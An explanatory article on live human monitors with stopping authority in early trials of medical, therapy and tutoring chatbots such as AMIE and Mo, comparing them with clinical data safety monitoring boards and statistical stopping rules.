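# Live human monitors with stopping authority in early AI deployment trials

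## What is a live human monitor with stopping authority?

A live human monitor is a person who follows each of an AI system's interactions as it happens. A monitor has stopping authority if they can halt the system, or take over from it, without asking anyone first. Developers sometimes use such monitors when they first try a system on real patients, pupils or road users. Safety drivers have long done this job in self-driving test cars, and more recently doctors, therapists and teachers have done it for chatbots.

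In a 2025 clinic study in Boston, patients with an urgent care appointment a few days away typed their symptoms to AMIE, Google's experimental diagnostic chatbot, while sharing their screen on a video call. A hospital doctor monitored each chat from the call, with camera and microphone off, reading each line as it appeared. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) list four grounds on which the doctor had to interrupt: an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else, serious distress over the chat, potential clinical harm in the chat, or the patient's request to end the session. If none of these came up, the doctor waited for the chat to finish, then came back on the call and corrected any mistakes AMIE had made.

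*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (2026), by two of the project's leaders at Google, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, compares this with the way trainee doctors talk to patients under a senior physician's supervision. It also calls this only "one paradigm" for keeping patients safe, and other trials have used different arrangements.

### Four choices in setting up a monitor

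How much a monitor can prevent depends mostly on when they see the output. With approval before sending, a person must approve each AI message before it reaches the user. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) used this arrangement in five UK secondary schools. A Google model drafted each maths-tutoring message, and a qualified teacher approved, edited or replaced it. A bad draft does no harm if the teacher spots it, but every message has to wait for a human. The doctor monitoring AMIE read each message at the same time as the patient, and so could prevent the next message but not the one already on the screen.

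Reviewing messages after they are sent is looser still. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes Mo, a medical chatbot from the French health insurer Alan. Mo answered patients directly, and a doctor had to check each message within 15 minutes. Patients typically replied in about a minute, and Mo sent roughly four messages per conversation, so a whole exchange could be over before the first review was due. The doctor also had to speak to the patient at the end, which partly made up for the delay.

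Monitors differ in what they can do. Alan's doctors could hide a message, which obliged them to take over the conversation. They could also stop Mo at any moment, after which it never resumed, and contact the patient directly in an emergency. The tutors could rewrite messages. In ExpandXR, an augmented-reality exposure therapy, the therapist could turn the intensity down or end the scenario. All of these acts are interventions. A safety stop is the narrower act of halting one interaction because a written safety criterion has been met. Formal permission to act is not enough. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that an overseer needs both the understanding to see that action is due and the control to carry it out. They warn against designs that give people the responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

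The number of interactions per monitor also varies. Each Boston doctor watched one patient at a time. The tutors could work with several pupils at once. In a small simulation after the school trial, they averaged 3.5 simultaneous sessions when approving drafts, compared with 2.3 when writing everything themselves.

Finally, the monitor's employer may have ties to the developer. The Boston monitors were physicians at the hospital, while Alphabet, Google's parent group, funded the study. Some of these monitors later graded AMIE's conversations, but never ones they had watched. Mo's monitors were the doctors of Alan's own chat service. Dartmouth researchers ran the 106-person trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot that also came from Dartmouth, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Monitors close to the developer know the product well but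 may be slower to record a stop that embarrasses the developer. How much this matters in practice is an open question.

Many arrangements called oversight fall outside the definition. In the pilot behind *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, staff looked at a conversation only after an automated alert, though always within two hours. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, therapists could look in on a group therapy chatbot and would have received an alert about harmful content, but none came. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes a coaching service in which a second language model reads every conversation and can pause it, and a therapist is notified afterwards. In arrangements like these, software does most or all of the monitoring, and a human may never see an error that the software misses.

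Full live monitoring is the exception. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found only a few with continuing human oversight. In two of these, clinicians supervised all of Therabot's responses and trained counsellors watched VCounselor in real time. Most of the others reported no human monitoring while people were using the chatbot.

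### Stopping a message, an interaction or a trial

"Stop" can mean three different things. A monitor can stop one message by blocking, rewriting or hiding it. A monitor can also end one interaction, such as a chat or a stretch of automated driving, while every other user's session continues. Finally, somebody can stop the whole trial, so that no new patient, pupil or passenger encounters the system until people have worked out what went wrong.

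An individual monitor does not have enough information to decide whether to stop the whole trial. Seven doctors shared the 100 conversations in Boston, or about fourteen each. Suppose, for illustration, that AMIE had made a dangerous error in 5% of conversations. A doctor who monitored fourteen would have had a 49% chance of seeing no such error (0.95^14) and a 36% chance of seeing exactly one. About six of the seven doctors would therefore have seen at most one error, and only someone who combined all seven doctors' records could see that there had been five.

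Some harm also comes too late for the monitor to see. A wrong reassurance can look fine on the screen, and Brodeur and colleagues had to review patients' charts eight weeks after their appointments to settle what had been wrong with them. A single conversation also has no control group, so a monitor cannot tell from it whether users are doing worse than they would have done without the system. Whoever decides about the trial has to judge the monitoring as well as the chatbot, and monitors are badly placed to do that because they cannot count the errors they missed.

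Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which examines accumulated data and can lead to redesigning or retraining the system. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* makes the same distinction for its own service, because checks on individual conversations don't show whether the system works as intended across thousands of them. The people doing each kind of oversight should be in contact, since a monitor who notices something strange can report it to those with a wider view.

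In clinical trials, oversight of the trial as a whole comes from a data safety monitoring board, an independent committee that reviews the accumulating results, and from stopping rules, which set out in advance when a trial must pause or end. The chatbot trials have used simpler safeguards. In Boston, recruitment paused as planned after the first ten patients until hospital staff had reviewed all the data, including transcripts. Alan opened Mo first to its own employees, then to a small share of its members and then to half of them, expanding only when the service had met set safety milestones. A doctor monitoring a single call could not have made either decision. Nor can a later review replace that doctor, because a review after the tenth patient comes too late to take back a message sent to the third.

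### Why trials put a person there

AMIE had already done well in consultations with trained actors. But actors work from a prepared case, while real patients bring anxiety, uneven health literacy and their own ways of describing things. Two people in the Boston study wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their records, one a pregnancy-related matter and the other a mental health problem, and the study excluded both.

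In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and had most of them consult one of three language models. When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message included only part of the necessary information. Two users described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

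The models were from 2024 and the participants were acting out scenarios rather than falling ill, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer systems. A more important result for the case for monitors came when the team repeated the experiment with language models playing the users. The simulated users scored better than the human ones, and their results were only weakly related to how the humans did. Exam-style questions predicted the failures no better. A developer with excellent simulated results therefore still does not know how often the system will fail with real people, and the first people to use it bear that risk.

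A monitor can reduce that risk because there is often a delay between an error and the harm it does. Bad medical advice injures someone only once they act on it. The Boston doctors could correct AMIE on the same call, before the patient's appointment, and Alan's doctors could hide a message and write to the patient within minutes. On a road, the delay may be a second or two. A monitor who can't intervene during the delay is too late to prevent the harm.

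### Counting what a monitor catches

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to act. The simplest way to score a monitor's performance is to sort every interaction by whether the system made an error and whether the monitor intervened.

| | Monitor intervened | Monitor did not intervene |
|---|---|---|
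| Error | caught error (*a*) | missed error (*b*) |
| No error | false alarm (*c*) | correct pass (*d*) |

With *N* for the total number of interactions, the measures follow directly:

- Sensitivity, the share of real errors that the monitor catches, is *a* / (*a* + *b*).
- The base rate, or how often errors occur at all, is (*a* + *b*) / *N*.
- The intervention rate is (*a* + *c*) / *N*.
- The false-alarm rate, the share of error-free interactions in which the monitor intervened anyway, is *c* / (*c* + *d*).

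One equation ties them together:

intervention rate = sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)

A trial's log gives the left-hand side. The three quantities on the right stay unknown unless somebody measures them separately, and very different combinations produce the same total. Here are two invented trials of 1,000 interactions each:

| | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the system | 10 | 90 |
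| Caught errors | 9 | 9 |
| Missed errors | 1 | 81 |
| False alarms | 1 | 1 |
| Base rate | 1% | 9% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 10% |
| Intervention rate | 1% | 1% |

In both trials the monitor stepped in ten times and was right nine times, so the logs would look identical. But only one user in trial A left with an uncorrected error, compared with 81 in trial B. A low intervention rate is equally consistent with a good system watched by an alert monitor and a poor system watched by an inattentive one.

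Real intervention rates also depend heavily on the monitor's instructions. Lizée and colleagues report that Alan's doctors hid 3 of Mo's 1,265 messages, or 0.24%. The school tutors changed 926 of 3,617 drafts, or 25.6%, about a hundred times as often. This difference doesn't mean the tutoring model was a hundred times worse, because the tutors had to revise each draft until they would have been happy to send it as their own. Their most common reason for a change was to keep the pace from frustrating the pupil. Whether such an edit counts as a caught error or a false alarm depends on how the trial defines an error, which is a good reason to write the definition down beforehand. The definition also determines whether the 45 other messages that Alan's doctors rated "poor" but left in view count as missed errors. The rate also depends on the unit being counted. If Mo's three hidden messages were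 in three different conversations, the rate per conversation was about 1%, four times the rate per message.

Errors that the monitor misses are the hardest to count. When the LearnLM Team had tutors review the drafts they had edited or rewritten, the tutors found five factual errors. That review could not have found errors in the 2,691 drafts that had gone through unchanged. To measure missed errors, someone has to reread interactions in which the monitor did nothing, or plant errors and count how many the monitor notices.

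## What can clinical safety boards and stopping rules teach?

In a drug trial, a data safety monitoring board advises on whether the trial should continue, guided by stopping rules that set how much evidence of harm or benefit is enough to stop it. The doctors who treat the patients do not make that decision, and often they don't know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, describes these boards in detail in its draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). FDA had not finalised the draft as of July 2026, so its March 2006 guidance still stood. Neither document is binding. US regulations require a board only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, but FDA strongly recommends one wherever participants risk death or serious illness.

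### How a board works

The trial's sponsor, the company or institute responsible for it, usually appoints the safety board's members. Most are clinicians who know the disease or people with experience running trials, and one should be a biostatistician. For a trial with unusually high risks, FDA suggests considering a medical ethicist. It also suggests considering an expert in informatics and technology, the closest the draft comes to mentioning AI.

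Board members can accept a fee for serving, but they should have no other ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. FDA is also cautious about members with strong views on a treatment, because they may not read the data fairly. The doctors who monitored Alan's chatbot Mo worked for Alan's chat service, so by FDA's standard they could not have sat on a safety board for Mo. FDA acknowledges that strict independence can rule out the people who know most about a treatment, because they have often worked with its developers.

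The board works under a written charter, which all members should accept before the first interim analysis (one made while the trial is still running), and ideally before the first participant enrols. The charter sets the meeting schedule, who may attend, which data the board will receive and the criteria for stopping early. Writing this down beforehand protects the result, because anyone who changes the plan after seeing the data may tailor it to them, knowingly or not.

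Meetings have an open and a closed session. Sponsors and investigators can join the open session, which covers recruitment, dropouts and data quality. Only the board and the statistician who prepared the analysis attend the closed session, where they compare outcomes between the treatment and control groups. Nobody else should normally see these unblinded results, even with the groups relabelled A and B. An investigator who knew that patients on the drug were doing worse might recruit different patients or care for them differently, making the final comparison unfair.

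Despite this access, a board can only give advice, and the sponsor makes the final decision. The board usually advises the sponsor to continue, and that report can be a single sentence. It can also recommend pausing enrolment, lowering the dose, warning participants or ending the trial. A trial may end because it is causing harm, because its benefit is already clear, or because it has too little chance of showing any benefit, which statisticians call futility. Howe, Macdonald and colleagues (2025), in *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, mention an American sepsis trial that stopped for futility after enrolling 1,563 of its planned 2,320 patients.

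### The Greenberg report and the CAST trial

The idea of a formal board dates from 1967, when outside advisers under Bernard Greenberg reported to the US National Heart Institute on how to run large trials across many hospitals. Somebody had to review interim results to keep patients safe, but the advisers did not think the people who designed and ran a trial could do so objectively. They therefore recommended a committee of outside experts. In the Coronary Drug Project, a large heart trial of the period, the investigators saw interim results by treatment group for the first two years. An outside committee then took over, according to *Emergence of Group Sequential Designs in the 70s and 80s*.

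The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared three drugs with placebo in people who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Irregular beats were a warning sign of sudden death, and doctors hoped that suppressing them would save lives. Enrolment began in June 1987 and was due to last three years, with the trial's safety board meeting twice a year. According to the casebook *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, the board recommended stopping two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989 because they were probably doing harm. Journal Watch (1991) reports that after ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

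A doctor treating these patients could hardly have noticed the excess deaths. People die after heart attacks without any drug, so each death would have looked like a result of the disease. CAST's planners had assumed that 11% would die suddenly over three years. Among ten patients on the drugs, an average of 0.8 would have died in those ten months, compared with 0.35 among ten on placebo. The third drug, moricizine, continued in a follow-on trial, which also stopped early because of excess deaths, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary by the trial's sponsor, NHLBI.

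### Why repeated looks mislead

Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of finding an effect that isn't there. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A drug that does nothing therefore has a 5% chance of seeming to work (or to harm) if the researchers look once, at the end. If they look at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 14%. With ten looks it is about 19%. Five looks at one trial produce fewer false results than five separate trials, which would give 23% (1 − 0.95^5), because each look includes all the data from the looks before it.

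The standard remedy is to demand stronger evidence at the early looks. John Haybittle and Richard Peto proposed a simple version in the 1970s: stop early only if the p-value, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance, is below 0.001, and use the ordinary 0.05 at the end. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a sliding boundary in 1979. For five looks, it requires the difference between the groups, divided by its standard error, to exceed 2.04 × √(5/*k*) at look number *k*. In terms of p-values, the boundaries for five looks are:

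| Look | No adjustment | Haybittle-Peto | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 5 (final) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.041 |
| Overall chance of a false finding | 14% | just over 5% | 5% |

A p-value of 0.01 at the fourth look would end the trial under O'Brien-Fleming but not under Haybittle-Peto. At the first look, the O'Brien-Fleming threshold is so strict that the trial would almost never stop, which suits a stage when a few patients can change the result. Under both rules, the final test is nearly as easy to pass as it would be without the early looks.

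Most early chatbot trials can't use these boundaries directly because they have no control group, but the underlying problem still applies. A developer who checks a dashboard of error rates every morning looks at the data far more often than any board, and will sooner or later see an alarming or reassuring week that is due only to chance.

### Why harm needs less proof than benefit

Boards usually require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, and FDA considers this usually appropriate. A false finding of benefit can put a useless treatment into general use, and it may be hard to run another trial afterwards. A false finding of harm deprives the sponsor of a product and future patients of a possible treatment, but it does not expose trial participants to more risk. CAST's planners went further and used a one-tailed test, which looks only for benefit. Proving harm was not the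 trial's main aim, and they did not expect any board to let a trial run until the evidence was strong enough to prove harm.

A lower threshold for stopping a trial over harm brings more false alarms, and the FDA warns that repeatedly checking for harm can mislead just as repeatedly checking for benefit can. The FDA also allows for exceptions to the lower threshold, such as when a treatment seems to be working and a board may want a more precise estimate of a side effect before giving up the benefit.

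Crossing a boundary doesn't always end a trial either. *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention* describes a hormone therapy trial in which blood clots in the veins crossed the stopping boundary. The board advised the trial's organisers to tell all participants about the risk, change the protocol to reduce it and publish the data, but didn't recommend ending the trial. Earlier, a strict automatic rule might have ended the trial because of an unfavourable trend in the hormone group, but the same board voted to continue and the trend later disappeared.

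### A harm rule for the first twenty interactions

Small trials often use a stopping rule that simply counts events. *Neoadjuvant irradiation of extremity soft tissue sarcoma with ions (Extrem-ion)* (Brügemann, Lehner and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a small radiotherapy trial in Heidelberg. The trial ends after one death from the treatment, two consecutive life-threatening reactions or five consecutive severe ones. The board decides whether the treatment caused each reaction, because the rule is reliable only if the right reactions are counted.

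An AI trial could use a similar rule: pause if two or more serious events occur in the first 20 interactions. If *p* is the true rate of serious events, and the interactions are independent, then

chance of a pause = 1 − (1 − *p*)^20 − 20*p*(1 − *p*)^19

The terms after the 1 are the chances of seeing no event and exactly one event.

| True rate of serious events | Chance that the trial pauses |
|---|---|
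| 1% | 2% |
| 2% | 6% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 20% | 93% |

Suppose the researchers would accept a system that seriously fails 2% of users but not one that seriously fails 10%. The rule would pause the 2% system about 6% of the time, which seems tolerable, but it would let the 10% system continue 39% of the time.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a single event triggers the pause, the trial pauses 88% of the time at a 10% event rate, but also 33% of the time at 2%. With a threshold of three events, false pauses fall below 1%, but the trial catches the bad system only 32% of the time. Reducing both errors requires more interactions. If the trial pauses at five or more events in 100 interactions, it pauses falsely about 5% of the time at a 2% rate and catches the 10% system about 98% of the time. However, five people must suffer a serious event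 before the trial pauses, instead of two.

Reusing the small rule brings back the problem of repeated looks. If the team starts a fresh count for each batch of 20, an acceptable system with a 2% rate has a 27% chance of at least one pause over 100 interactions. That may still be tolerable, since a pause is less disruptive than a permanent stop. The Boston trial of AMIE scheduled its early pause after ten patients regardless of what had happened, so the pause needed no threshold.

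The calculation also assumes that the monitor notices every event. If the monitor catches only half of them, a system with a true event rate of 10% has a recorded rate of about 5%, and the chance of a pause drops from 61% to 26%. The protection offered by a stopping rule that relies on live monitors therefore depends on their sensitivity, and researchers who have not measured that sensitivity cannot tell how protective the rule is.

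### The Daejeon protocol

Researchers at Daejeon University in South Korea have written unusually detailed stopping rules for a trial without a board. Back, Choi and Youn (2026), in *Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent*, plan to randomise 86 elite athletes to either a wordless relaxation recording or an AI voice coach for anxiety before competitions. Each athlete has three sessions a week for four weeks. No clinician watches the sessions live. Software searches the transcripts for signs of risk and grades them. Level 3 leads to an immediate call to the athlete's emergency contact and, if the study psychiatrist thinks it necessary, to the emergency services.

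According to the protocol, the trial has no board because it is small, short and at a single centre, the coaching is non-invasive, and nobody will analyse its benefits before the trial ends. The university's ethics board and the study psychiatrist take over a board's safety functions. FDA also says that a board may be impractical in a short trial if enrolment ends before the board can usefully meet. If a short trial still needs close safety oversight, FDA suggests either planned pauses that give a board time to review the data, or a quicker arrangement such as an independent monitor.

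The researchers must suspend enrolment and all further sessions in any of these cases:

- The software raises a second level 3 alert, counting all athletes together.
- An athlete attempts suicide or dies by suicide.
- An athlete enters psychiatric hospital, and the study psychiatrist considers a link with the trial at least possible.
- Some other serious adverse event happens, and the psychiatrist reaches the same judgement about it.
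- A reviewer finds a level 3 false negative, meaning a remark that deserved a level 3 alert but that the software missed.

The principal investigator must act on the same day, notify the ethics board within 24 hours and send it a report within five working days. Athletes already in the trial continue to fill in questionnaires so the researchers can keep monitoring them. Enrolment can resume only with the ethics board's approval, and the researchers have committed to publishing every suspension.

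The false-negative rule is the most useful one for other AI trials to copy, because it makes a monitoring failure a reason to stop even if nobody was harmed. Its strength depends on how thoroughly sessions are audited. A clinician will audit a random 10% of sessions, plus every session in the week before a serious alert, an adverse event or a withdrawal for psychological reasons. If the software misses a cry for help and none of those events follows within a week, the audit has only a one in ten chance of finding it.

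The rule about two alerts has a different weakness. As written, it counts alerts whether or not an emergency is confirmed, and Back and colleagues tune the software to raise too many alerts rather than too few. If all 43 athletes in the coaching group complete their 12 sessions, there will be 516 sessions. If the software raised a false level 3 alert in one session in 200, false alerts alone would have a 73% chance of suspending the trial. The researchers will measure the false-alarm rate before enrolment but have set no limit on it.

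The safety reviews also lack a clinical safety board's independence. The principal investigator and the study psychiatrist conduct them together, at least once during enrolment and again at the end. The ethics board is outside the team, but it relies mostly on what the team reports.

### The Penda Health trial

A much larger AI trial did have a board. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 16 Penda Health clinics in Kenya. The tool read a patient's record as a clinical officer typed it and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Patients never saw its output, and officers were free to ignore it. The researchers randomised 103 officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients in twelve weeks.

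An independent board of five people reviewed safety data on a schedule, starting after the first 1,000 patients. It could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. Investigators had to report each serious adverse event to the board within 48 hours of learning of it. The trial had no formal rules for stopping early for benefit, because the tool advised clinicians and did not manage patients itself.

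When a trial enrols quickly, even an early review comes after many patients have joined. If patients had enrolled at an even pace, the thousandth would have joined on about the ninth day. By the time that patient had completed the two-week follow-up, about 2,600 people would have enrolled.

The independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events (27 hospitalisations and 6 deaths) to the tool. In an unplanned exploratory analysis, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group had died or gone to hospital. That is reassuring about large effects, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with anything from a 70% fall in the odds of a serious event to nearly a doubling. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe but caution that the lack of a difference is not evidence that the two groups were equally safe.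 After the board's first meeting, two outside academics calculated that detecting a modest effect on such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial.

A separate panel of doctors found problems that the outcome figures did not show. They read 1,000 of the tool's outputs that came with red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, including 11 that were clearly so. Bad advice need not affect outcomes, because officers could disregard it and many mistakes in primary care do no lasting harm. A board that received only reports of deaths and hospitalisations could not have known how often the tool gave bad advice.

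### When the model changes during the trial

A drug's formula normally stays the same throughout a trial, but a developer can change a chatbot overnight. If the chatbot relies on another company's model, that company can change or withdraw the model. Small software mistakes can also undermine the comparison that a board depends on. In the Kenyan trial, a configuration error briefly gave AI Consult to some officers in the control group and affected 45 consultations before the team corrected it.

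Back and colleagues deal with this by freezing the coach, so nothing they learn during the trial may change it. They will use a dated version of the language model, since a general model name can switch to a new version without warning. If a software fault or a supplier forces a change, they must record it as a protocol deviation and report it to the ethics board.

Freezing the system means all the data describe the same system, but if monitors discover a dangerous fault, the team must either leave it in place and rely on the monitors to catch it, stop the trial, or fix it and accept that the trial now concerns a different system. FDA's draft does not cover software updates, but two of its principles help. If participants face an imminent hazard, the sponsor should make the necessary change as quickly as possible. People who propose other changes should not have seen the comparative results.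 A trial could therefore allow urgent safety fixes at any time and hold all other updates until a planned break.

The event count should restart from zero after any substantial update. Suppose the old version caused no serious events in 60 interactions and the new one causes two in its first 20. The combined rate is 2.5%, close to the rate researchers would accept in the earlier example, but the new version's rate is 10%, which would pause the trial under the two-in-twenty rule.

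Restarting the count also creates a loophole, because a developer who updated the system after every 20 interactions would never gather much evidence about any version. A version that seriously failed one user in ten would have a 39% chance of getting through its 20 interactions without being stopped. A protocol could close this loophole by limiting the number of updates or setting a minimum number of closely watched interactions for each new version.

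A single board for a whole programme of trials may also suit AI. FDA describes boards that oversee several related trials of the same product, so that a safety problem in one can inform decisions in the others. AI trials may be related in a similar way, because several chatbots may run on the same underlying model. If a rare failure occurred once in each of five small trials, a board overseeing all five would see a pattern where each team on its own would see bad luck.

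### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The FDA distinguishes harms that a single case can reveal from harms that can only be detected by comparing groups of patients. A sudden collapse in white blood cells is so unusual that one case suggests the drug caused it. Older people have heart attacks whether or not they take the drug, so only a higher rate in the treated group would suggest that the drug contributes to them.

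Chatbot errors divide in the same way. If a chatbot tells someone with the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to lie down in a dark room, a doctor reading along can see the error immediately without a control group, and waiting for a board would be dangerous. But if people using a therapy chatbot become slightly more isolated over two months, a monitor can't detect it without a comparison group, just as CAST's doctors couldn't detect the pattern in their patients' deaths.

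In many early AI trials, nobody can make the comparison because every participant uses the AI. AdvaMed, the device makers' association, complained that FDA's draft seems to overlook trials without control groups, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The draft does briefly address them and suggests that a board can still be useful, for example by comparing results with historical data. That comparison requires records of how similar patients fared before the chatbot was introduced.

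Live monitoring also changes the data a board would review, which has no close parallel in most drug trials. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in five of 100 conversations and the monitor corrects four of them. At most one patient comes to harm, so a board looking only at outcomes would be judging the chatbot and the monitor together, and would conclude that the system was fairly safe. If the developer then removed the monitor, the number of patients at risk would rise from one to five without any change in the software. To judge the chatbot itself, the board would need the monitor's record of every intervention and a check on a sample of the conversations the monitor let pass.

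## What did live monitors do in trials of medical, therapy and tutoring chatbots?

Live monitoring of chatbots is best documented in four trials. AMIE and Mo gave patients medical information, Therabot offered therapy, and LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, helped pupils with maths. Monitors rarely stopped a chat outright. More often, they reworded a message, added advice or contacted a user. The researchers also did much of the safety work before any chat began, by deciding who could take part.

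### AMIE in a Boston clinic

AMIE's trial ran from April to November 2025 at a Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center primary care practice with about 40,000 patients. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and medical history, gave them a summary to correct, and then presented some possible diagnoses. It worded these tentatively, as things to discuss with the doctor, and offered next steps only if the patient asked. It also drafted a plan of tests, treatment and follow-up, but Brodeur and colleagues kept these plans for research and did not show them to patients or doctors. The monitors therefore had less to guard against than if AMIE had given patients a treatment plan.

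Clinic staff had already judged that the participants did not need emergency care. The study excluded people with a known pregnancy. It also excluded people with a mental health complaint, because the team had never tested AMIE on psychiatric problems. The monitoring ruled out anyone who had only a phone, because the monitor needed to see the patient's screen during the video call. People over 60 made over half of the clinic's urgent care visits in those months, but only 39% of the study's patients were 50 or older.

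The seven doctors who served as monitors trained on the four grounds for interrupting a chat and on a safety plan for each. Brodeur and colleagues kept the grounds broad so that many kinds of trouble could qualify. Monitors often began a session with technical support, because many patients needed help with the login, microphone or screen sharing. At the end, the monitor filled in a short form on whether there had been a safety interruption and, if so, what kind. A different doctor always saw the patient at the appointment.

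No monitor stopped a chat. On three occasions, a monitor spoke to the patient about the conversation, either during it or at the end. In one case, the doctor asked more about the symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. In another, the doctor explained which developments should lead the patient to seek emergency care. In the third, the doctor corrected the date of a past operation that AMIE had placed in the future.

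Of the doctor's three remarks, only the one about the wrong date involved a statement by AMIE that is known to be false. In the other two, the doctor added something AMIE had left out. Omissions are harder to spot than false statements because nothing on the screen looks wrong. These two remarks also matter more for safety, since both were about emergencies. The extra questions about symptoms came close to the third ground for a stop, potential clinical harm. A more cautious doctor might have stopped the chat at that point, and the trial would then have reported one safety stop.

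Brodeur and colleagues report no safety stops in 100 conversations, but the better denominator is the 114 patients who started a chat. The study recruited until 100 patients had finished one, and a chat that a monitor had stopped could hardly have counted as finished. Of the 14 patients who did not finish, seven had technical problems or departed from the study protocol, five had a system failure, and two turned out to have a complaint that the study excluded. None of these was a safety stop, so the count stays at zero. In another trial, counting only finished chats could leave the stopped ones out of the denominator, or out of the report altogether.

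#### Three remarks or six corrections?

These figures come from the preprint. A peer-reviewed version has since appeared in The Lancet, according to Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026). Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) also gives zero safety stops, but reports that doctors corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement.

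The counts most likely differ because they define a correction differently. Monitors filled in a form about safety interruptions, but they were also supposed to clear up errors and answer questions in a talk after every chat. A count that includes small additions from those talks would be higher than three. The words "as many as" may also mean that the categories overlap, so that one chat could be counted as both corrected and added to. The made-up statement could be the misdated operation. On either count, no chats were stopped, and monitors intervened in between 3% and 6% of them.

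The 98 are the patients who also attended their appointment. Of the other two, one had recovered by then, and the other could not have a video appointment under state law because they were outside Massachusetts that day. Both later saw their own doctor and had come to no harm.

#### What the monitors thought, and what others found later

Five of the seven monitors gave interviews after the study. They found AMIE thorough, mostly agreed with its assessment of the case, and noted that it could steer a rambling patient back to the important details. Once a chat began, they had little to do but watch. Older patients took longer, partly because they typed slowly and had more illnesses and medicines to describe. The monitors worried mostly about problems that might arise: AMIE could misjudge an urgent case, worsen a patient's health anxiety, or lead a doctor to fixate on the wrong diagnosis. They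 compared it to a resident (a qualified doctor still training in a specialty) who works well under clear supervision.

Eight doctors later rated the transcripts, with three rating each case. They judged almost all the conversations favourably, but found that AMIE had asked too little about past illnesses in two cases, family history in four and medication in one. None of the monitors' three recorded remarks was about these omissions. Most of the omissions may have been harmless, and the raters thought it was acceptable to leave out family history in almost half of all cases. A missed question about medication could matter more, and a doctor reading along could have noticed it.

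Monitors could not catch some other errors. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses left out the final diagnosis in 10 of 98 cases. In 46 of the 98, the final diagnosis depended on a test, such as a scan or blood work, whose results the monitor did not have during the chat. The appointment was supposed to catch such errors, and the clinic's doctors received AMIE's transcript and summary to help them prepare. They returned surveys for 60 appointments. For 16 of these, they had not had a chance to read the material. For the other 44, they called it helpful 33 times and somewhat harmful once.

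The trial also covers two versions of AMIE. After 50 conversations the system had become slow, so the team replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting a minimal loss of quality. If the count restarts after a substantial update, as a careful stopping rule would require, the trial has about 50 conversations for each version rather than 100 for one. The planned safety pause came after the tenth patient, so it covered only the first version.

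Brodeur and colleagues add that patients may have behaved differently because they knew a doctor was watching. They may have been less inclined to challenge AMIE with claims they had found online. Such challenges can lead a language model to give unsafe answers, and they would be more common if patients used a chatbot alone at home.

### Mo at Alan

Alan tested Mo in a chat service that its members already used to ask doctors questions. The trial ran from 30 September to 20 October 2024 and used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral that are now about two years old. Its error rates are a poor guide to current systems, but its monitoring procedure is still one of the most detailed on record.

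In the first round of screening, Mo set aside 640 (41%) of the 1,566 conversations that members began while it was active. Human staff handled these because the question was about insurance or paperwork or because the member showed signs of mental distress. Among the remaining 926, Lizée and colleagues offered Mo to a random 474 members and left the other 452 with doctors alone. Members offered Mo could decline and wait for a doctor. Of the 474, 340 started a conversation with Mo and 298 completed it.

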